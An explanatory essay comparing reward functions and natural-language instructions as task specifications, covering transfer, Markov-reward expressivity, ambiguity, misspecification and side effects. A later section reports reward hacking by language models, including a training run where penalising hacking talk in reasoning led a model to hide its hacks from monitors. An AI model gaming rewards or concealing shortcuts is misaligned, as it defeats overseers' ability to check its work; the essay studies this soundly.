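# Natural-language instructions and reward functions as transferable task specifications

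## Task specifications and the claim that rewards transfer best

A task specification is what a person gives an agent, such as a robot or a computer program, to tell it what to achieve. It may be a function that gives situations numerical scores, a formula in logic, or an ordinary sentence like "move the cup to the bedroom". Agrawal (2022), in *The Task Specification Problem*, argued that the main obstacle to general-purpose robots is communicating human knowledge to the machine.

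For a quarter of a century, the usual view in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to collect numerical rewards, has been that a reward function is the best way to specify a task. The main reason is that it transfers, meaning that it still produces the intended behaviour after the environment changes. But robots and software agents increasingly receive their tasks as sentences, and some researchers now make the same claim for language. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026), a paper on coordinating groups of agents, contrasts reward functions that suit one environment with descriptions in words, which can be used in a warehouse, in a kitchen or on a construction site.

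### The Markov decision process

The older view uses a mathematical framework called the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward function that gives a number to each state or to each pair of state and action, and the dynamics, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, and the agent's job is to find the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

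A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1 and usually close to 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t by γ<sup>t</sup>. With γ = 0.99, a single reward of 1 is worth about 0.90 at step 11 and 0.74 at step 30, so an agent that maximises the discounted sum will hurry even if it isn't told to.

Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for the best action in a state s (with a different letter for the discount factor):

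$$\delta^*(s)=\arg\max_{a}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here r is the reward, p is the dynamics, and V(s′) is the value of the next state, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from then on if it acts optimally. The best action maximizes the immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would make an expert's behaviour optimal. Behaviour cloning, the simpler alternative, learns a policy directly by copying the expert's action in each state, without inferring the expert's goal.

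### The cup in two houses

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) uses simulated houses in which a robot receives commands such as "move the cup to the bed". The robot moves on a grid and can step forward one tile, turn left, turn right, or interact, which picks up an object within a metre or puts down the one in hand. Suppose the command is "move the cup to the bedroom", and in the first house the cup is three tiles ahead of the robot and the bedroom is five tiles to the left of the cup.

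The task can then be written as a list of actions: forward three times, interact, turn left, forward five times, interact. These eleven actions work in the first house. In the second house, the kitchen is behind the robot and the bedroom is at the far end of a corridor. The same list takes the robot to a bookcase, where it tries to pick up a cup that isn't there, and then into the bathroom, where it tries to put the cup down.

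A full policy is more robust than a list of actions because it specifies an action for every tile, so a robot can carry on after being nudged off course. But if its entries have the form "if on tile (4, 7), facing north and holding the cup, turn left", they are useless in a house where tile (4, 7) is inside a wall.

As a reward, the task is 1 when the cup reaches the bedroom and 0 otherwise, regardless of walls, doors and distances. The robot has to work out a new route in the second house, but the same reward still specifies the right behaviour. However, someone has to write the reward in terms of cups and bedrooms. "1 when the cup is on tile (9, 2)" is an equally legitimate reward function for the first house, but in the second it is as useless as the list. Fu and colleagues avoid this problem by computing the reward from what the robot sees, so that one reward can serve houses whose grids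 have nothing in common.

The same sentence can be used in the second house, but whether the cup arrives depends on the system that turns the sentence into motion. A sentence can also be a list of actions. "Turn left, walk down the hallway, go through the door" fails in the second house for the same reason the earlier list did. Fu and colleagues deliberately kept such commands out of their data because they remove the planning from the problem. The reward and the sentence therefore transfer as long as they name the goal and leave the route open, while the list of actions does not transfer.

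### The claim of 2000

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, first posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived three algorithms for it, with the aim of acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. They based their case for inferring rewards on the claim that the reward function, not the policy, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of a task. Other researchers have repeated this line ever since, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes it from the paper.

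Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the claim, add the value function V to the list of inferior candidates, and call the claim a presupposition on which reinforcement learning rests. "Presupposition" seems the right word, since they offer the claim as a reason to learn rewards, not as a finding.

The formula above shows the reasoning behind the claim about transfer. Abbeel and Ng point out that the reward and the transition probabilities together determine the value function and the optimal policy. The dynamics p appear in the formula twice, directly in the sum and again inside V, which depends on p, while the reward r is a separate term. A policy therefore combines what the person wanted with how one particular environment works, and the two can't be separated using the policy alone. If the dynamics change, the old policy may be wrong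 in any number of states, but the same reward can be used in the formula with the new dynamics to get a new policy.

Abbeel and Ng use the example of highway driving. A driver trades off considerations such as following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, and a slight preference for the middle lane. Replaying a good driver's exact path would fail because the traffic is different each time. But the weights the driver puts on these considerations can stay the same from one trip to the next, and those weights are the reward function.

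All of this assumes the expert's actual reward, but inverse reinforcement learning may return a different one. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits any given policy. In the extreme case, as The Gradient explains, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal and so is consistent with any expert's behavior. Someone who watches a single delivery in the first house cannot tell whether the expert wanted the cup in the bedroom, near a window, or just out of the kitchen, and in the second house those three goals may put the cup in three different places. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) is among the papers that prove when an inferred reward does transfer.

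The claim still appears, but in a more careful form. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward, unlike a cloned policy, can "in principle" transfer to unseen dynamics. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) says only that in certain cases identifying the reward may tell more about a task than learning a policy directly.

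Ng and Russell were comparing two objects inside the same mathematical setting, and a sentence was not one of the candidates. An instruction is not a policy, since it gives no action for any state. It isn't a reward function either, since it assigns no numbers. It can carry information about both. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so your robot will learn*, studied how people might convey a reward function in words and separated instructions, which they define as information about the desired policy, from descriptions. (Most robotics papers use "instruction" more loosely, for any sentence that tells the robot what to do, including one that only names a goal.)

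The network that receives the sentence does resemble the policy of 2000. An instruction-conditioned policy takes a sentence and observations as input and returns an action. With the sentence held fixed, it is an ordinary policy for one task, and changing the sentence makes it a policy for another. The best-known current form is the vision-language-action model, a pretrained network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot actions. The old argument against policies applies to such a network, because it was trained in particular houses with particular dynamics, but not to the sentence. If the training covered enough different houses, the argument may not weigh much against the network either, but that has to be settled by experiments rather than by the formula.

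### Every specification needs an interpreter

Neither a reward nor a sentence moves a cup. Something has to turn the specification into behaviour, and that something is the interpreter.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, an agent that maximises reward. They separate the question of what the task is from the question of how Alice conveys it to Bob, and suggest treating reward as an answer to the second. Reward is then a kind of language for communicating with agents like Bob. Abel and colleagues also remark that if Alice thinks of her task as a description in ordinary words, a reward may fail to convey it, because words and rewards work at such different levels of abstraction.

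Abbeel and Ng had noted the same gap in a footnote. They write that a driver's true reward function may be easy to state in English, for example as "personal happiness", but hard to express as a function of the states in a form that a learning algorithm can use. A bedroom is easier to define than happiness, but a robot with a camera still needs software that recognises cups and bedrooms before its optimiser can use the reward "1 when the cup reaches the bedroom". For the command "go to the fruit bowl", Fu and colleagues suggest that the reward could simply be a fruit bowl detector. Using that reward requires the detector, which must also work in the second house.

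A reward depends on a state description, which determines when the reward is given, and on an optimiser, which finds the behaviour. If the dynamics are known, the optimiser can plan by starting from any guess at the values V and applying the formula repeatedly. Rawat and Rust explain that these guesses converge on the true values. If the dynamics are unknown, the agent has to learn by trial and error in the new house, with a real cup.

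A natural-language instruction depends on a trained network that both interprets it and controls the robot. Fu and colleagues count this as a weakness because the entire system fails if either ability fails to generalise. They concede that the network has the advantage of being able to act in a new house straight away, which matters when there is no time to train a new policy there or when trial and error would be unsafe.

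Comparing a reward alone with a sentence alone therefore tells us very little. A fair comparison includes the reward's optimiser and state description, and the sentence's trained network. Even then, the choice of these components can easily bias the result. The reward looks unbeatable if it comes with a flawless detector and a complete map of the second house, but the sentence could look just as good if its network was trained on ten thousand houses.

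Some systems use both natural-language instructions and reward functions. *The End of Reward Engineering* proposes a system in which a person describes the desired behaviour in words, a large language model translates the description into reward code, and the agents train on that reward. If such a system works in a new warehouse, its success is due partly to the description and partly to the reward function generated from it.

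### Four things that can change

People mean different things when they say a specification "transfers", and the same reward function or instruction may still work after one kind of change but fail after another.

The second house has a new layout and possibly new objects, so its states are different. A policy or reward stored as a table over the old states has no entries for the new ones.

New dynamics are a subtler change. The house and its tiles stay the same, but the floor is wet or the cup is heavier. Villin and colleagues mention the mass and friction of objects in a robotics lab and the road conditions in a driving simulator. Much of the theory of inverse reinforcement learning concerns this kind of change. The decision processes in their paper share states, actions and the expert's reward, and differ only in where the agent starts and what its actions lead to. A guarantee for such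 processes only partly covers a second house. If both houses fit on one grid, a wall can count as dynamics because it determines which steps succeed, but a bedroom in a new place cannot, at least when the reward refers to the bedroom by its tile.

A new body changes the available actions. If a legged robot replaces a wheeled one, the old policy chooses among movements that the new robot can't make. A reward that depends only on states is unaffected, but one that includes, say, a small penalty for every turn of the left wheel needs rewriting. Real cases tend to combine several changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could help train another car in another city, which involves a new body, a new layout and very likely new dynamics.

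Finally, the interpreter can change while the house and the robot stay the same. A reward transfers safely between exact optimisers, because any two will reach the same discounted sum, but most learning agents are not exact. Abel and colleagues recall an older distinction between two roles of reward, defining the task and laying "bread crumbs" that help the agent to learn it. The cup reward only defines the task. A planner with a map handles it easily, but an agent that learns by trial and error receives nothing until it happens to carry the cup into the bedroom, which may never happen. A correct reward can thus fail with a new interpreter, though anyone can still use the reward to check whether the agent failed. That check is less firm with a sentence, because two networks may interpret the same six words differently, and then someone has to ask the person who gave the command.

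## How short each kind of description is, and what it can express

Ng and Russell called the reward function the most succinct and most transferable definition of a task. The number of bits a description needs depends on what its interpreter already contains. The simplest measure of succinctness is the length of the message given its interpreter, which is how much a person has to send once the rest of the system is in place.

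### Counting the interpreter

Suppose the first house, where the robot has to take the cup to the bedroom, has 100 tiles. The robot has four actions, so naming one takes two bits, and the list of eleven actions takes 22 bits. A full policy needs an entry for each combination of 100 tiles, four headings and 101 places for the cup (any tile, or the robot's grip), which is 40,400 entries, or about ten kilobytes. For the reward, suppose the robot's software already tracks a thousand true-or-false facts about the house, including "cup in bedroom". The reward only has to pick out that fact, which takes ten bits. "Move the cup to the bedroom" has 27 characters, or 216 bits without compression.

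Ng and Russell were right that the reward is shorter than the policy, which is about 8,000 times as long. The sentence is longer than the reward but much shorter than the policy. The list of actions is shorter than the sentence, but it fails in the second house, so a short description doesn't necessarily transfer.

If the robot has a camera instead of that list, the reward must include a detector that decides from images whether the cup has arrived. In *RM-VLM*, Parac and Ardon (2026) used a general vision-language model with 31 billion parameters to make such decisions for simulated robots. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 62 gigabytes, about 50 billion times the length of the ten-bit reward. A detector for cups alone could be far smaller but would be no use for the next task.

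The alternative is to count message and interpreter together, with the interpreter spread over the N tasks it serves:

$$\text{length per task}=\frac{L(\text{interpreter})}{N}+L(\text{message})$$

If a 62-gigabyte network can follow 27-byte sentences, the network and its instructions take less storage than a separate ten-kilobyte policy for each task once there are more than about six million tasks. A thousand commands in each of six thousand houses would be enough, because every house needs its own policies. For one robot doing one job in one building, the ten-kilobyte policy is far smaller.

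Neither measure includes computing time. A planner is perhaps a page of code, so it adds almost nothing to the length of a reward, but it has to run again in every new house. A network that follows instructions does most of its computing during training, before the robot has entered any of those houses.

### Who pays for a short sentence

The word "bedroom" is a short description only for a reader who already sorts rooms roughly as the speaker does, because its seven letters hold no information about beds. People acquire such categories in childhood. A network acquires them from training on very many texts and images, and whoever trains it does the work that lets everyone else use short sentences afterwards. If the categories don't match, the speaker has to lengthen the message ("push the drawer until its front is flush with the cabinet"). If the reader shared no concepts with the speaker,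 the message would have to be something like the detector itself.

Parac and Ardon's results give an idea of how much a badly shared concept can hurt performance. Their vision-language model, used without further training, judged from images whether simple statements about a room were true, and a simulated robot learned from rewards computed from those judgments. On "open both the drawer and the window", the robot succeeded 98% of the time, the same as when it learned from correct labels. On "close the open drawer and window, then re-engage both locks", it succeeded 53% of the time, against 97% with correct labels. The model was least reliable at recognising closed drawers and windows. "Closed" is about as short as "open", but it was a much worse description for this model. Since the model's judgments were used to compute rewards, the problem isn't limited to instructions.

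### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

A short message is only useful if it can express the task. A Markov reward depends on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state, but not on anything earlier. To find out what such rewards can express, Abel and colleagues distinguished three things that a person might mean by a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable;
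- an ordering of policies, from better to worse, possibly with gaps;
- an ordering of trajectories, meaning the sequences of states and actions that single runs produce. Their example is to reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or else just get to a subgoal in under twenty.

They proved that each type includes tasks that no Markov reward captures. Their smallest case has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. A household example would be a robot that goes back and forth between the kitchen and the hall and can either mop or vacuum in each. Its owner wants it to mop one room and vacuum the other, but doesn't mind which room it mops.

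Write V(m, v) for the discounted reward of mopping the kitchen and vacuuming the hall, and so on for the other three policies. Whatever numbers the owner attaches to the actions in each room,

$$V(m,v)+V(v,m)=V(m,m)+V(v,v)$$

because each side contains the same four rewards with the same discounts. The two policies on the left therefore can't both be better than the two on the right. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount factor or the dynamics doesn't help.

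The owner could settle for a reward of 1 for mopping the kitchen and 1 for vacuuming the hall. That makes one acceptable policy optimal, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that some Markov reward will do this for any single deterministic policy. But if the robot can't mop the kitchen one day, it vacuums there and then vacuums the hall too, because that still earns a reward. The owner would have wanted it to swap the two jobs and mop the hall. Skalse and Abate also argue that agents rarely find the best policy in complex environments, so a reward has to rank the imperfect ones correctly too.

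These failures also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested whether any reward could express them. The test uses a linear program, which efficiently finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. In nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible, and their share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets don't represent what people want from robots, however, so Skalse and Abate's work on three familiar kinds of task is more useful for that question.

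When a task has several objectives, such as speed and few breakages, it has been proved that a single Markov reward orders policies correctly only if the overall objective is a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, such a reward therefore cannot express strict priorities, where no gain in speed makes up for any loss of safety, or goals like "as fast as possible, provided that breakages stay below a limit".

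Attitudes to risk are another problem for Markov rewards. Skalse and Abate compare a policy that always earns 5 with one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 5.5, but a cautious person may prefer the certain 5. Economists model this caution by applying a concave function, such as a logarithm, to the total, so that each additional unit counts for less. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can reproduce this for all trajectories, at least with a discount factor of 0.5 or more. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories alike, their totals can differ only in scale and by a constant, so one total can't be such a concave function of the other. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking may depend on how much the agent has already earned, which a Markov reward can't take into account.

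Their third kind of task concerns what the agent could do, whether or not it does it, such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". To turn this into a reward for one house, someone has to work out every state from which there is a way back, allowing for things like a door that locks behind the robot. In another house the list is different. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express such a task for any given dynamics, but that no single reward does so for all dynamics, unless the dependence on what is possible makes no real difference. Abel and colleagues had similarly found that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no one reward works in all of them.

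This is an exception to the 2000 argument, because here the reward is as tied to one environment as a policy is. A reward function that took the dynamics as an extra input would avoid the problem, but standard algorithms don't accept one. The English sentence needs no rewriting for the second house, though a network may still ignore or misinterpret it. There is no matching theorem about English, which has no fixed rule for turning sentences into orderings of policies.

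### What memory repairs

One solution is to give the reward a memory. If the mopping robot remembers which task it did in the last room, it can receive a reward of 1 whenever it does the other task. The standard way to add this memory is a reward machine, a small automaton whose state changes when certain events occur, with rewards that depend on those changes. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) gives the example of a miner who must first find equipment, then collect gold or platinum, and finally go to market. The market visit is the same in both cases, but the reward is 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. As *Reward Machines* (2020) explains, such rewards become Markov again once the agent's state includes the machine's state, so ordinary learning algorithms still work.

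Parac and Ardon gave an agent in a grid world the command to visit six objects, always red before blue and blue before green. The agent succeeded 98% of the time with an expert-written reward machine and a vision-language model to identify the objects. When the same model instead judged progress or success on the whole command, the success rate was zero, even though those agents' policies had their own memory.

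Memory also helps when a camera misses part of the scene. A reward computed from a single image is the same for any two identical images, even if the cup is in the cupboard in one case and broken behind the sofa in the other. *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which presents a reward model of this type, suggests adding memory or access to the whole trajectory.

A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can't keep an open-ended count. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) uses a richer language that can. Risk aversion would need a running total of the agent's reward, and a finite machine can store only a limited number of totals. Memory doesn't help express "always be able to return", because a history records only what happened, not what else was possible.

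Even unlimited memory leaves some tasks out. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, consider the goal of making something happen with at least a certain probability, with no credit for exceeding it. A delivery contract that requires 95% of parcels to arrive on time has this form. Suppose a run scores a if the parcel is on time and b if it is late. A policy that is on time with probability p then has the expected score

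$$p\,a+(1-p)\,b$$

which is a straight line in p. It can't rise up to 95% and then go flat. Subramani and colleagues compare seventeen ways of specifying objectives, temporal logic among them, and argue that none is both expressive enough to dominate the others and easy to optimise with current techniques.

This counts against rewards only if the tasks are reasonable. Subramani and colleagues note that if no score for whole trajectories can represent someone's preferences, those preferences must violate at least one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for consistent choice between gambles. They leave open whether the axioms or the preferences are at fault. People sign contracts with thresholds, so dismissing the preferences as confused seems hasty. The mopping task isn't evidence either way, because remembering one fact was enough to fix it.

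### Rates of exchange

The theorem on several objectives leaves rewards with weighted sums, and weighted sums are where ordinary instructions do badly. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) scores each answer from a language model by

$$r=-(C+\lambda_L L+\lambda_E \mathbb{1}_E)$$

where C is the cost in dollars, L is the waiting time, and the last term applies only if the answer is wrong. The two λs are prices, one for waiting and one for an error. Suppose a second costs one cent and an error two dollars. A model that costs five cents more and takes thirty seconds longer is then worth using only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than 17.5 percentage points. Nobody could get that figure from "be quick, but accuracy matters more".

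If an instruction doesn't state a price, the model has to supply one. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on whether to accept money for an inconvenience on a user's behalf. The price at which they would accept an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Putting the request in the first person lowered GPT-4o's price from €5.32 to €2.49 and raised DeepSeek V3's from €1.82 to €4.41. Llama 3.3's price was €0.96 in English and more than €1,000 in Chinese. All six models are now old, and newer ones may give more consistent prices, but even a consistent price would be a guess at what the user's hour is worth.

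Adjectives don't seem to control models reliably either. In auction experiments, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) found that models told to be risk-averse set reserve prices, the lowest they would accept as sellers, close to those they set with no instruction. Telling them to be risk-seeking raised the prices, so the models may have been cautious to begin with. *UtilityBench* (2026) tested four models on questions where some errors are worse than others and refusing is sometimes better than answering. A simple hint about refusing made all four answer less often. A reminder to assess each question's risk before answering had inconsistent effects and brought no substantial improvement.

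Training can set such a preference much more exactly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning an open-source model towards a utility function at two chosen levels of risk aversion. Both levels could then be estimated with high precision from the model's choices between options that were not in its training data.

Language can still state a rate of exchange. "Count each second as one cent and each error as two dollars" conveys the same thing as the formula if the model does the arithmetic. People rarely write instructions that way, often because they don't have the numbers. Abel and colleagues quote an earlier remark by Littman and colleagues that it is hard to assign a meaningful value to scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork. Whoever writes the reward has to choose a value anyway, and the optimiser will treat a wild guess as exact. An instruction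 like "Try not to scuff the walls" doesn't require a made-up number.

### Goals as programs

Some descriptions combine the vocabulary of a sentence with the exact scoring of a reward function. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, asked people to invent single-player games in a simulated child's bedroom with balls, blocks and other objects. They collected 98 games in ordinary English and translated each by hand into a short program. Every program has a section for how to play and one for scoring, and some also have sections for setting up the room or ending the game. An interpreter converts the program into a state machine, much like a reward machine, and computes the score from a recording of someone playing.

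In one game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. The program for this game combines reusable pieces, such as holding an object, an object being in motion, and one object being on another, using words like "then" and "until". Ignoring which objects were involved, Davidson and colleagues counted 126 distinct structures across all the games. The five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences, while half of the 126 appeared only once. A language with short names for the common structures can therefore briefly describe much of what people invent, but it also needs a way to build the rare ones.

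The translation no longer has to be manual, at least for tasks with clear steps. Parac and Ardon had a language model write reward machines for twelve commands, ten times each, and 114 of the 120 were equivalent to the experts' versions. The other six were malformed. When they gave the model the experts' list of relevant facts, it got all 120 right.

Games with scoring rules are relatively easy to translate into programs, but Davidson and colleagues still excluded six games as unclear or underspecified and two as too complex. They expect the translation to lose some of the meaning. Two listeners may also interpret the same words differently, in which case no single program is correct. Davidson and colleagues write that it isn't obvious what the program would be for a goal like "I want to do well in school".

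## What rewards and instructions leave open to interpretation

"I want to do well in school" doesn't specify what counts as doing well. The words "ambiguous", "vague" and "incomplete" name different faults in such sentences, though people often use them interchangeably. A reward function has only some of these faults.

### Two beds and one cup

Suppose a homeowner tells a robot "Put the cup by the bed", but the house has two beds, one in the main bedroom and one in the guest room. For the same job, a programmer writes a reward function that gives 1 when the robot first sets the cup down within 50 centimetres of a bed, and 0 otherwise.

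A specification is ambiguous if it has more than one reading. The instruction is ambiguous because "the bed" could mean either bed. The same words would be clear in a house with one bed, so an instruction can become ambiguous just because the robot has moved. The reward has one reading, under which either bed will do. If the programmer had written "distance to the bed" with a one-bed house in mind, the program might crash in this house or use the first bed in its list, but it would still have only one meaning.

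A specification is vague if it has borderline cases. A cup on the bedside table is by the bed and a cup in the hall isn't, but a cup on a windowsill a metre away might or might not be, even if there is only one bed. The reward has a sharp boundary at 50 centimetres, which the programmer had to invent. The exact figure matters more than it would if the robot aimed for the middle of the permitted area. With a discount factor of 0.99, each step saved is worth about 1% of the reward, so the best policy is to put the cup down as soon as it is within 50 centimetres, probably on the floor at the foot of the bed. Most people who heard "by the bed" would put it where someone lying down could reach it.

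A specification is underspecified if it leaves out something that matters to the person who set the task. For example, an owner who tells a robot to "put the cup by the bed", or rewards it for doing so, also wants the tea to stay in the cup and the robot to walk around the vase in the hall. Neither the instruction nor the reward mentions tea or vases. This differs from ambiguity, because none of the instruction's possible meanings is about a vase. A robot can notice that there are two beds and ask which one, but it has no reason to ask about the vase unless it already has some idea that vases matter.

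Finally, a specification is misspecified if it is definite but describes something other than what the person wanted. The instruction is misspecified if the owner says "bed" out of habit but plans to spend the evening on the sofa. The reward is misspecified even for an owner who would be happy with either bed, because a straight-line distance of 50 centimetres includes a strip of the bathroom on the other side of the bedroom wall. A robot that comes from that side can leave the cup there and collect the full reward, although in ordinary English that spot is not "by the bed".

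The reward avoids ambiguity and vagueness only because someone made every choice in advance, either in the formula or in the detector that recognises beds. Where the sentence would have been vague, a bad choice makes the reward misspecified. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that rewards are always misspecified to some degree. In its model, the true reward is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent maximises a proxy. The model also assumes that, given the true reward, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment. Roughly, whoever wrote the proxy didn't know which house the robot would enter, so they couldn't have known about the bathroom wall.

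### Silence as indifference

Both specifications leave out the vase, but the omission has different consequences. A reward function gives a number to every situation, whether or not its author thought about it. In a given house, with known dynamics and a fixed discount factor γ, each policy π then has a single value from the starting state s₀:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

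A reward function gives every policy an expected return, and any two returns can be compared, so the reward ranks every policy against every other. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) makes the same point about trajectories, which a reward and a discount factor together rank by their expected sums. People's preferences can leave some behaviours uncompared, but any reward they write will compare them. Abel and colleagues describe a small grid world with a goal square and a fire, where the task is usually described as reaching the goal quickly. That description doesn't distinguish walking into the fire from standing still forever. A reward of 1 for the goal and nothing for the fire ranks those two behaviours equally.

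Ties of this kind sound harmless, since the robot might do the right thing anyway. But suppose the route through the vase takes ten steps and the route around it takes twelve. With γ = 0.99 and a reward that mentions only the cup, the values are

$$0.99^{10}\approx 0.904 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.99^{12}\approx 0.886$$

and the optimal policy breaks the vase to save two steps. If the vase counts for nothing, any advantage outweighs it, however small. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) quotes an earlier warning by Amodei and colleagues that an objective focused on one aspect of the environment "may implicitly express indifference" over the others.

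A penalty of 0.02 for breaking the vase would have been enough here. The hard part is remembering to include it, along with penalties for everything else in the house that can break. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a designer has to specify what to do and the much larger set of things not to do. Designers easily forget these preferences because their surroundings already satisfy them. Shah and colleagues compare this to the frame problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence that a description of a change must also state what stays the same.

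Reading the reward function doesn't help find such gaps, because a weight of zero on vases looks the same whether the designer decided they didn't matter or never thought of them.

Deliberate indifference can also be hard to express in a reward function. Suppose the owner of the robot that can mop or vacuum in the kitchen and in the hall will accept any combination that includes some mopping. Three policies are then acceptable, and the fourth, vacuuming in both places, is not. The identity that ruled out "mop one and vacuum the other" also applies here, so if the three acceptable policies have equal values, the bad one has the same value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) reports this pattern in another environment with two states and two actions, where any reward that ties three policies also ties the fourth. The owner can avoid this tie by adding a small reward for mopping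 in each room. All three acceptable policies then have higher values than the bad one, but mopping both rooms has the highest value, even though the owner doesn't prefer it to the other two.

A reward can leave nothing open to interpretation, but a short reward has to leave things out. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that any policy is optimal under some reward. Its simple construction gives 0 for each action the policy might take in a state and −1 for every other action. A robot with that reward will walk around the vase if the policy does. However, this reward copies the policy entry by entry, so it is as long as the policy and just as specific to one house.

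### A penalty on the wrong thing

Adding a term to a reward can repair an omission, but the new term may be misspecified. Language models that learn from rewards sometimes take shortcuts, known as reward hacks, which earn the reward without doing the task as intended. A model might write code that recognises the test cases instead of solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes out before it answers.

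Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

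These percentages have different bases, so it helps to combine them. If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks the model discussed openly fell by only about a tenth. On this assumption, the 61% drop in hacking-related terms greatly exaggerates even the fall in open hacking.

This was one small run, separate from any production model, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other training. The cause is clearer, because talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after the reasoning had been hidden.

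The penalty was neither ambiguous nor vague, but a model could avoid it either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and Google wanted only the first. A model can disobey the instruction "don't take shortcuts", but no reading of it lets a model comply by taking a shortcut and not mentioning it. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

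### Silence as a default

The instruction "Put the cup by the bed" doesn't specify whether to go through a vase in the way or around it, so the interpreter has to choose. A person chooses from habit and general knowledge, while a trained network does whatever its training made likely. If the network learned from the movements of people who walked around furniture, it will probably go around the vase, even if none of its training sentences mentioned one.

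The network's habits fill in what the instruction leaves out, which is a large advantage when the habits are good. But the owner can't read this part of the specification, because it is inside the network, and a different network may have different habits. With a reward, anyone who has a map and a planner can compute the optimal route and discover the problem with the vase before the robot moves. There is no such calculation for an instruction, so the owner has to test the network or trust it. Experiments are needed to find out what happens when agents act on incomplete requests.

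The difference between instructions and rewards is smaller if the system that learns from the reward has habits, as the interpreter of an instruction does. An exact optimiser that starts from nothing is indifferent to anything the reward leaves out. A pretrained network that receives a little further training on a reward may keep many of its old habits where the reward doesn't specify what to do.

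Several researchers have tried to give reward-maximising agents sensible defaults. The simplest default is to leave things as they are. Shah and colleagues tested a penalty on any difference from the starting state, which protected the vase. But in a room with a toy train running around a track, the robot immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays where it is. A less crude default penalises the loss of options. Breaking a train is irreversible, so a robot with this penalty left it alone. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, the agent similarly tries to preserve its ability to pursue other, randomly chosen rewards. These agents avoided side effects without anyone having to define a side effect.

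These penalties contain no information about what people want. In another of Shah and colleagues' rooms, the owner wants a train to keep running, and the robot can pick up batteries and insert them to power it. Both penalties count using up a battery as damage. When the specified reward was only for reaching a door, robots with either penalty let the train stop.

Shah and colleagues' own method looks for the missing preferences in the state of the house. If Alice has been living there and the vase in the middle of the room is still intact, she probably cares about it, since someone who didn't would likely have knocked it over by now. The algorithm considers possible reward functions for Alice and works out how probable each one makes the present state of the room. It then adds the inferred reward to the one the designer wrote:

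$$\theta_{\text{final}}=\theta_{\text{Alice}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{spec}}$$

Each θ is a list of weights on features of the room, and λ sets how much the written reward counts. The robot avoided the vase and the train, and kept the battery-powered train running. In an orchard where the written reward was zero, it picked apples because it had found two in a basket.

The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken. The intact vase then gave no evidence about her preferences, and the robot broke it on the way to the door. Both cruder penalties saved that vase. I think a bigger limitation for anyone hoping to use this on forgotten preferences is that the algorithm was given the dynamics and a hand-written list of features. The list included the number of broken vases, so someone had already thought of vases.

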